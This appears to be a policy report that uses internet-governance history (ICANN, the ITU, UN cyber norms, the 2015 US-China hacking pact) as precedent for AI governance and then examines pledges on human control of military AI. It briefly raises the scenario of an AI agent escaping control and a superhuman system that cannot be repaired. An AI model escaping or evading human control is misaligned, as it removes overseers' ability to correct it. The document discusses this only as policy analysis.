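Some parts of the internet need a single coordinator. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, manages the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .cn. If countries used different lists, the same address could lead to different websites. After ICANN was created in 1998, the US Commerce Department kept final authority over changes to the list.

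China, Brazil, Iran and others wanted to transfer US authority over ICANN to an intergovernmental body. In September 2005, shortly before a UN summit in Tunis, the EU surprised Washington by also proposing a larger role for governments. The United States refused. The summit left ICANN alone and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that is open to companies and campaigners as well as governments but can't make binding decisions.

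Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance made the US role harder to defend. In March 2014 the Commerce Department offered to give it up, on condition that no government or group of governments took over. Engineers, companies, campaigners and officials then spent two years writing new rules for ICANN. The European Commission supported the change. China took part in ICANN's work but continued to argue for more authority for governments. Senator Ted Cruz tried to stop the handover, and four American states sued to block it. A judge refused their request, and the US contract ended on 1 October 2016.

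ICANN faced a difficult test of its neutrality in 2022, when Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's top-level domains after the Russian invasion. ICANN refused. But the handover is only a limited precedent for AI. The Commerce Department had rarely used its power over the list, and American companies gained from keeping the internet unified. An American lead in chips is worth much more to Washington than that power was, and sharing it would not improve American models.

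### Attempts to give governments more control

The split over the role of governments became most visible in Dubai in December 2012, at a conference the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) had called to update its 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Some states wanted the new text to cover matters such as spam and network security. American negotiators feared that this would give governments a legal basis for controlling the internet. Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WCIT-12)* noted that the treaty's definition of telecommunication was broad enough to add to that fear, since it covered any transmission of signals, writing, images or sounds.

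The ITU usually works by consensus, but its 2012 treaty talks in Dubai collapsed after delegates voted on whether to recognise countries' right of access to international networks. According to ITU's *The treaty signing process explained*, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to sign did so on the spot, compared with 112 in 1988. The other 55 included the United States, the EU's members and Japan, but also Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT split after split vote on internet governance resolution* (2012). eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* reported that the American ambassador, Terry Kramer, said his country could not sign the treaty in its current form.

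China signed the 2012 treaty. Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* pointed out that some countries were now under the 2012 text and the rest under the 1988 text. The split made little practical difference to the network, because engineers had never needed the treaty to connect it. A similar split would do much more harm to a treaty limiting AI training.

In 2019 Huawei, with support from China's industry ministry and state-owned operators, proposed that the ITU develop "New IP", a replacement for some of the internet's basic protocols. Huawei argued that future uses such as holographic calls would need faster and more predictable connections. Critics feared that the design would make it easier for state-run operators to identify users and cut them off. The IETF replied that Huawei had not shown why engineers could not improve the existing protocols. American and European officials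 objected to moving the work to a body of governments. The proposal had stalled by the end of 2020.

### The UN review of December 2025

The old dispute returned when the UN reviewed the results of the Tunis summit 20 years later. CircleID's *WSIS+20* reports that the negotiations came close to failure. On 12 December 2025, five days before the final session, governments challenged 55 of the draft's 127 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document. Russia and some developing countries wanted a separate track for governments inside the Internet Governance Forum that could negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the forum would not accept this because it would have changed a meeting of equals into one that states controlled.

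The president of the General Assembly wrote a final compromise overnight. It asks the forum to help set up a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders", which lets each side claim it won. A group of leading American technology organisations had urged the State Department to keep supporting the forum. The United States spoke last and did not call for a vote.

The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which all 193 members let pass, made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and declared that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". The UN secretariat put the cost of strengthening the forum at about $1.4 million, including six posts, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). In the same session, the American delegate objected to "international governance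 of the Internet" and to the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The G77 group of developing countries and China complained that the text required too little of rich countries.

| Dispute | United States | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP or OSI, 1980s | Paid for TCP/IP but officially adopted OSI | Favoured OSI | Joined the TCP/IP internet fully in 1994 |
| Control of ICANN, 2005 | Kept its own authority | Wanted a larger role for governments | Wanted an intergovernmental body |
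| Dubai treaty, 2012 | Refused to sign | Members refused to sign | Signed |
| Release of ICANN, 2014–2016 | Gave up its authority | Supported the handover | Took part but wanted more authority for states |
| New IP, 2019–2020 | Opposed | Officials opposed | Industry ministry and Huawei proposed it |
| UN review, 2025 | Accepted with many reservations | Defended the open forum | Accepted but wanted more for developing countries and governments |

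The US, the EU and China kept using the same protocols throughout these disputes. China blocks many foreign websites, but its censorship system runs on TCP/IP like the rest of the internet. The shared protocols have survived because they leave each government free to control much of the internet within its borders. Domestic controls can still disrupt access in other countries. In 2008 a Pakistani operator tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally cut off much of the world from the site for about two hours.

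### Eleven norms for states

Talks on how states should behave online began in small groups of experts, the first of which the UN convened in 2004. The fourth group had experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and Estonia (Savage, *2015 GGE Norms*), but the EU itself had no seat. The group's report recommended 11 voluntary norms (UN Group of Governmental Experts, 2015). These included several that the United States had wanted, such as those on critical infrastructure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. The experts only noted a rival code of conduct from China, Russia and four Central Asian states.

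Three of the norms are prohibitions. States should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or harm its emergency response teams. The other eight ask states to do things:

- cooperate on security
- consider all the evidence before blaming anyone
- exchange information on crime and terrorism
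- respect human rights
- protect their own infrastructure
- answer requests for help
- keep supply chains secure
- report software flaws

Several would translate easily into rules for AI agents.

| Cyber norm of 2015 | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Do not knowingly let others use your territory for wrongful acts | Act on a warning that an agent running in your data centres is attacking another country |
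| Answer requests for help when critical infrastructure is under attack | Help to trace and shut down an escaped agent |
| Do not harm another state's emergency response teams | Do not hack or spy on the staff of the incident channel |
| Report software flaws and available remedies | Tell the other country about serious flaws you find in its models |

The experts also suggested that countries classify incidents by scale and seriousness and name contacts to handle the serious ones. Washington and Beijing could use both ideas in their AI channel.

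The norms have not stopped states from breaking them. In December 2015, five months after the experts reported, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. The United States and Britain later blamed Russian military intelligence. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American energy, water and transport networks, probably to disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied the accusation. The norms gave other governments an agreed standard to cite when they complained, but no institution decides who carried out an attack or imposes a penalty.

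### Failure, two rival tracks and a permanent forum

The next expert group failed in June 2017 over how existing law applies to cyberattacks. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) identified three points of dispute: the right of self-defence, the laws of war, and countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal but that a state may take in response to another state's illegal act. In *Explanation of Position*, the American expert, Markoff (2017), concluded that countries unwilling to affirm these rules believed they could act online without limits.

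Policy Forum's *The need for clarity in international cyber law* names Russia, China and Cuba among those that rejected the draft. Cuba objected to treating a malicious use of computers as equivalent to an armed attack. Lawfare called the controversy "manufactured", because earlier groups had already accepted that international law applied. But Cuba's worry had some basis, since a clear statement that a hacked country may strike back mainly benefits countries that have the power to do so.

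In 2018 Russia proposed a working group open to every UN member, and the United States proposed another small expert group. The Council on Foreign Relations described a clash between Russia and China on one side and the United States, the EU and their allies on the other. A UN committee approved both proposals, the Russian one by 109 votes to 45 and the American one by 139 to 11, according to CADE's *UN General Assembly decides to continue GGE and establish an open-ended group*. The UN has 193 members, so at least 55 countries must have voted for both rather than choose a side. Many governments may be just as reluctant to choose between the rival American and Chinese groupings on AI.

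Both groups produced reports by consensus in 2021, and in July 2025 a successor to the Russian-backed group agreed to create a single permanent forum. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, welcomed the forum as the first permanent UN mechanism on cybersecurity. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* noted that the forum's full name combines competing Russian and French proposals.

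The UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security held its first full session in New York in July 2026, and the old disagreements continued. Binding Hook's *From launch to delivery, the UN’s new cybersecurity mechanism faces old divides* (2026) reports that Russia wants the option of new binding rules, while the EU wants countries to apply the existing norms first. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reported that China was the only delegation at the March launch to stress that developing the rules further was as important as applying them.

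In the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security, any state can block a decision and can also exclude an outside organisation without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counted 50 exclusions among the first 92 applicants. Many were researchers or network operators whose knowledge the forum needs. A UN body on AI with the same rule could lose the people who test AI models.

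The forum also inherited a directory of national contacts for emergencies. Compiling it has proved much easier than getting governments to rely on it. Experts recommended such a directory in 2015, but in 2026 EU Cyber Direct still listed making it a working crisis tool among the forum's likely early tasks.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for a US-China deal on AI is the agreement on commercial hacking that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole their designs and business plans. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with such theft, and in April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions for cyberattacks. By late August, newspapers reported that US officials had prepared penalties against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security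 official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington two weeks before his own visit.

On 16 September Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. He repeated the threat of sanctions even while announcing the agreement, and asked, "Are words followed by action?", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Obama, China’s Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015).

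The two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage (Conventus Law, 2015). The deal did not ban spying for national security, so it did not cover the huge theft of American government personnel records that officials had discovered that spring. Washington also gave up nothing, since Obama insisted that the United States did not steal secrets for its companies.

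Some of the other terms would be worth adding to the AI incident channel. The two countries promised timely responses to requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and planned to meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of those responses. In November 2015 the G20, which includes the EU, adopted a similar pledge against commercial theft.

### Did the hacking stop?

The best-known measurement came from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its customers. *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 262 intrusions since early 2013 that FireEye attributed to 72 groups probably based in China. Monthly intrusions fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

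The timing complicates any claim that the agreement caused the fall. The decline began around the middle of 2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met, though the numbers stayed low afterwards. FireEye's analysts thought several things had contributed:

- The American charges and the threat of sanctions had raised the cost of getting caught.
- Public reports had exposed many of the hackers' methods.
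- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which made it harder for military hackers to take private work.

Another possibility is that the hackers became better at hiding. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, and China's civilian intelligence service appears to have taken over work from less careful military units. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported attempted intrusions at seven technology and pharmaceutical companies within three weeks of the agreement.

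By 2018 the American government had concluded that the theft was continuing. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with breaking into more than 45 technology companies, among other targets, over many years. The Trump administration had a reason to find violations, because it was using Chinese theft to justify its tariffs. But the charges contained detailed evidence, and several allies supported them. China denied the accusations.

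Most plausibly, American pressure temporarily reduced the most visible theft, and the agreement helped prolong that reduction. China could accept a narrow promise because keeping it was less damaging than facing sanctions just before a state visit. The regular meetings lapsed under Trump, and the trade war then removed much of the reason for restraint, because tariffs were coming anyway. The AI channel has a similar weakness, since it depends on the trade truce.

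The same formula would also be harder to apply to AI. The 2015 promise depended on a distinction between stealing for commercial gain and spying for national security. If Chinese hackers took the weights of an American frontier model, they could be used to run both a company's chatbot and an army's targeting system, so Beijing could defend the theft as ordinary intelligence work.

### Europe's market and its sanctions

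The EU had little part in the 2015 bargain, but it changed how companies everywhere handle personal data. Its General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, applies to any company that offers goods or services to people in the EU. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU also lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, which gave countries such as Japan and South Korea a reason to bring their rules closer to the EU's. Brazil adopted a similar law in 2018.

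Even the United States changed its surveillance rules in response to the EU. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's highest court struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States because American intelligence agencies could access it too easily. In 2022 Joe Biden ordered limits on that surveillance and created a court to hear Europeans' complaints. The EU obtained these changes without a treaty, by threatening the data flows that American companies depended on.

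China's 2021 privacy law borrowed many of the duties that European law places on companies and allows fines of up to 5% of turnover. But Beijing adapted the rest to increase its own control. The law leaves the state broad access to data and requires security reviews before companies send large amounts of it abroad. Other countries could be similarly selective with the AI Act. They may well copy its tests and labels, but they are less likely to copy its restrictions on the police.

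Europe has had less influence over how states behave. The EU created a system of cyber sanctions in 2019 and first used it in July 2020, against people and organisations from Russia, China and North Korea. One of them was Zhang Shilong, whom the United States had charged 19 months earlier. All 27 members have to agree to each listing, which slows the response. The sanctions freeze assets and ban travel, which may have little effect on a government hacker who never leaves China. In July 2026 the EU's foreign service, the EEAS, highlighted the EU's largest cyber sanctions package, against Russian targets, in *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), so the earlier measures had evidently not ended the problem.

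### Which of these AI resembles

Agreement on the internet's protocols lasted because any network that left would have lost connections. If 1,000 networks share one protocol, every pair can communicate, which makes 499,500 possible connections. If half of them switch to an incompatible protocol, each group of 500 has 124,750 connections, and the total falls to 249,500. The networks that switched lose connections, as do those that stayed.

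A safety limit on AI has no such built-in penalty. An American model works just as well if a Chinese company ignores the limit, and the Chinese company may gain by ignoring it. A safety limit is therefore much closer to the rules on hacking, which states broke when they saw an advantage in doing so.

Compatibility is useful in some parts of AI. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a free standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it, as did Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, without any agreement between their governments. Incident reports also benefit from a common format, because a warning is useful only if the recipient can read it. The same is true of labels for AI-made content, which other companies' software has to recognise.

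Safety rules might spread along with such standards. For example, banks and online shops could refuse to deal with AI agents that lack an identifier showing who operates them. Companies would adopt the identifier to keep their agents useful, and investigators could use it to trace mistakes. But an agent that broke in with a stolen password would not need to show its identifier, so the standard would help least in the most dangerous cases.

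The IETF's engineers agreed on a way to sign internet addresses so that criminals can't redirect visitors to false sites. They published the current version in 2005, yet most .com addresses still don't use it. The owner of the address does the extra work, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Engineers can therefore agree on a good safety standard and still see few companies adopt it, unless customers or governments insist.

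### Those who reject the comparison

The UN defines internet governance as governments, companies and civil society developing rules in their respective roles. CircleID considers this definition suitable for AI as well and sees no need to invent a new one. Others doubt that the comparison helps. In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), the internet governance scholar Milton Mueller argued that AI is not a distinct technology that one institution could govern. He described it as the latest development in a system of chips, networks, data and software, and warned that governing all of it as "AI" would mean controlling the whole digital economy. Mueller would instead address particular uses and harms. This approach is persuasive for chatbots or hiring software, but less so for frontier models, which a few identifiable companies train in a few very large data centres.

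The internet's engineers could repair a protocol after it failed. Supporters of binding limits worry that if an AI system far beyond human ability escaped control, there might be no chance to repair anything, and a body like the IETF has no power to stop a company from building one. For that reason, the MIRI draft treaty borrows from arms control, with inspectors and a chip register. These concerns are a good argument against relying on rough consensus for the most dangerous systems, but they do not apply to incident formats or agent identifiers, where trial and error does little harm.

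AI models also differ from TCP/IP in who owns them. Public money paid for TCP/IP, and no company could charge for it or withdraw it, whereas the companies that own the best AI models can do both. This weakens the comparison more for closed American models than for open Chinese ones.

Although the internet and AI differ technically, governments are already carrying their positions on the internet over to AI. The United States opposes international control of the internet and rejects the UN's AI panel on similar grounds. China's latest paper for the UN cyber forum extends its old principle of cyber sovereignty to "digital sovereignty", which includes each country's right to choose its own AI, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). The EU asked the same forum to work on what AI means for cybersecurity, with outside experts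 taking part. Some of the diplomats also work on both issues. Egriselda López of El Salvador, for example, chairs the cyber forum and co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI.

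## Whether the powers can agree on human control of weapons

The only real restraint American and Chinese leaders have announced on their own use of AI is that people should stay in charge of certain military decisions. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this for nuclear weapons in November 2024. Two years later, Scott Bessent reported a broader understanding between Donald Trump and Xi. The incident channel, by comparison, doesn't restrict what either country may do.

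Human control of weapons is the best test so far of whether the United States and China can agree on more than holding talks. It should be one of the easier subjects, because a rule about how armies use AI doesn't require a register of chips, and commanders have their own reasons for wanting weapons they can control. If the two countries can't write a clear rule here, they will probably struggle to agree on limits that would make them give up more.

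### The nuclear statement of 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during an Asia-Pacific summit, and affirmed, in the American wording, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They signed nothing, but each government included the point in its own account of the meeting. They also agreed, more vaguely, to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

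In July 2024 China suspended official arms control talks with the United States in protest at weapons sales to Taiwan. American diplomats and the unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had both promoted the idea of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the approaching summit probably gave the two governments a reason to agree on a sentence about it. The sentence required little of either government because, as far as outsiders know, neither had planned to let a computer launch a nuclear attack.

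Biden and Xi's statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France went further in 2022, committing to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" that decision. "Informing" would cover the early warning systems that alert a president to an attack, and decision-support software that ranks possible responses. Camp and Bachman summarise Biden and Xi's statement as an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, which is broader than what the leaders said.

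A false alarm in 1983 shows why early warning matters. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few, and reported a malfunction. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket launches. If Petrov had passed on the alarm, Soviet leaders would still have decided whether to fire, but with only minutes to do so and on false information.

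The 2024 statement does not rule out replacing an officer like Petrov with an AI system. This omission may become more dangerous because, according to the Pentagon, China is building an early warning system that would let it launch its missiles before incoming ones land.

### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Bessent described the newer understanding in several ways in a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, as quoted by AsiaOne. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In a later answer, he spoke only of not launching a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

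A rule about "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit. A rule about major operations might not, though it would cover an invasion or a wave of air strikes, which no government is likely to begin without human involvement anyway. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed, because an officer who switches on a weapon in the morning is, in a sense, involved in everything it does that day.

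The Chinese account doesn't settle the matter. Xiong's Xinhua report presents the general remark about keeping AI "under human control" as Xi's own view, but states plainly that the two sides agreed on an action plan.

American diplomats gave a third version that week at weapons talks in Geneva. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, they said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, a weaker claim than Bessent's "agreed".

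The governments have not published a joint text, or matching accounts like those of 2024. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Trump and Xi probably discussed the principle and approved of it, but the public evidence for an agreement is mainly one interview with the Treasury secretary, who has no military command. The nuclear statement covers much less, but there is better evidence that both leaders accepted it.

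### What counts as human control

Armies already use several arrangements that a spokesman could describe as human involvement.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each attack before the weapon fires | A drone pilot firing a missile at a vehicle on the screen |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop a weapon that otherwise fires by itself | A warship's Phalanx gun shooting at incoming missiles in automatic mode |
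| No human after launch | Chooses the area and the type of target beforehand | Israel's Harpy drone, which searches for radars and dives into them |

"Human oversight" is a loose term that can mean testing a weapon, writing the rules for when troops may switch it on, or investigating mistakes afterwards. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without requiring anyone to approve each shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control", a stricter phrase that governments would still have to define.

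UN guidance describes an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Harpy clearly fits that description. China's definition of an *unacceptable* autonomous weapon is far narrower. In papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, China listed five features:

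- It is lethal.
- No human controls it at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns by itself and develops in ways that humans did not expect.

The Harpy, which China bought from Israel in the 1990s, does not learn, so it lacks at least one of the five features a weapon must have to fall under the ban. An engineer could keep almost any weapon outside the ban by adding a way to recall it. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so China can support the ban and give up almost nothing.

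In September 2026 the 128 countries in the Geneva talks, including China, agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This is useful progress, but governments that share a definition can still disagree about which autonomous weapons to forbid.

Even a human in the loop may add little protection. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile. The soldiers controlled the decision to fire, but they had about a minute to make it and no better information than the system gave them.

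### How each power has signed and voted

The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military AI in February 2023. Countries that endorse it promise to respect international law, keep people accountable and give priority to human oversight. Camp and Bachman counted 55 endorsements by early 2025, none from China. The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits, the first of which was held in The Hague in February 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text.

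The UN General Assembly has also voted on autonomous weapons since 2023. In October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

| Text or vote | United States | China | EU members |
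|---|---|---|---|
| Hague summit call to action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Most endorsed |
| American-led political declaration, 2023 | Proposed | Did not endorse | Most endorsed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained | For |
| Seoul summit blueprint, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Most endorsed |
| A Coruña summit text, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Some endorsed, including France and Germany |
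| UN committee resolution, October 2026 | Against | Not among the five against | None against |

The non-binding call to action from The Hague is the only text in this list that both the United States and China accepted. The American position has changed most. Under Biden, the United States wrote its own declaration and voted for the first UN resolution, but under Trump it opposes even a call for negotiations. China has mostly avoided leading or blocking these efforts.

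The EU has no single position because its members set their own defence policies. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven countries leading the campaign for a treaty in 2026. France and Germany joined a group of 50 states that asked in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). A month later, the Guardian listed both among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Both reports may be right, since a government can support negotiations and still hope for a weak result.

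### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. They can add protocols that restrict particular weapons, but only by consensus, and they last did so in 2003. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

Before their review conference in November 2026, the seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, suggested spreading 30 days over 2027 and 2028. The United States wanted five years just to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, dismissed that and said governments could negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

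Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate" after an all-night session on the last day. On 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They put off deciding whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

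About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Before the conference, Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cited the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' claim of 130 supporters worldwide. The Guardian listed China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Because China defines autonomous weapons narrowly, that position commits it to little.

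ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement", and the campaigner Beatrice Fihn calling it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Fihn seems closer to the truth. The new mandate has an end date, but the consensus rule will let Russia or the United States block a binding protocol just as easily in 2028.

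Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept, while the Russians deliberately wasted time. The United States may object less to human control itself than to a treaty that would let other countries judge whether it had complied. A bilateral pledge avoids both such outside judgment and Russia's veto.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, without the countries that object, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, China and Russia never joined either treaty. Five EU members near Russia have left the landmine treaty since 2025 because they want the weapons for their own defence. If Russia ignored a ban on autonomous weapons, the same five countries could leave that too.

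### Whether a pledge would have mattered in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The Guardian reported that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Their targeting system, Maven, uses AI and is made by the American company Palantir. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

Nobody has publicly established what caused the mistaken strike on the school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but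 the company's Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The software may have suggested the school as a target, failed to warn about it or had nothing to do with the error.

A promise of human involvement would probably not have saved the school. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. If he is right, American forces were already following the rule that Bessent announced in November. A person who approves a target from an outdated file makes the same mistake whether or not AI helped compile it.

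The number of reviewers and the time they have may matter more. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all takes 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A large military can supply that many people, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets well before the war.

The Guardian also cited media reports that the American military wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, spending ten minutes checking each target would require 167 people working at all times. A team of 20 could spend 72 seconds on each target, little more than the Patriot crew had in 2003.

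Human involvement helped in the near-miss over the Chinese cargo ship, in the same war, because the senior analyst who caught the mistake had the time, knowledge and standing to stop the operation. A better pledge would protect those conditions, perhaps by requiring recent images of every target, a second reviewer for any target near a school or hospital, and a written answer to every warning.

### What outsiders know about Chinese military AI

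China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so they have no comparable record of strikes. In its official strategy, China has predicted a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare since 2019. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that uses a DeepSeek model and can drive itself on support missions. A parade in Beijing that September included uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and underwater drones.

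This does not show who would approve an attack. Chinese defence experts have complained in their own journals about poor data and systems that officers would not trust. The party leadership, which insists on tight command of the army, also has good reason to limit what machines can do without human approval. But China has published no known equivalent of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so other governments have no detailed Chinese rule by which to judge its conduct.

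### How either side could check

Satellite images can't show whether an officer approved a strike. A software update could also let a drone strike without human permission, without changing how the drone looks, so inspectors would learn little by counting drones.

Battlefield evidence can sometimes show whether a person approved an attack. If a drone keeps finding new targets after jamming has cut its radio link, nobody can be approving each attack. However, some drones in Ukraine can follow a target by themselves after a pilot has chosen it. Investigators would need to know when someone chose the target, and they may not be able to learn that from the wreckage.

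Records would be more informative. Each military could log who approved an AI-assisted strike, when and on what evidence, and immediately give the other side a digital fingerprint of the log. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the log's contents but stops matching the log if anyone alters it. After a disputed strike, the military could show the log to reviewers both sides had accepted, who would check it against the code. The reviewers could detect later tampering, but not an entry that was false from the start or an officer who approved targets without reading the files.

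Neither military would routinely open its logs to the other, because the logs would reveal intelligence sources and methods. The two countries might accept reviews of the logs only in a few serious cases, such as an attack on a hospital or on the other country's ship. For nuclear launch decisions, even these limited reviews would expose too much, and each side would have to rely on the other's published policy and on its own spies.

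As a more realistic start, both countries could publish their rules on who must approve which actions. Their officers could also meet once a year to discuss complaints, as American and Soviet naval officers did, and the planned military memorandum on crisis communication could provide for those meetings. When Trump and Xi meet in Miami in mid-December, they could publish one agreed sentence, in both languages, that defines a "major" military action and specifies whether being "involved" means approving each attack.
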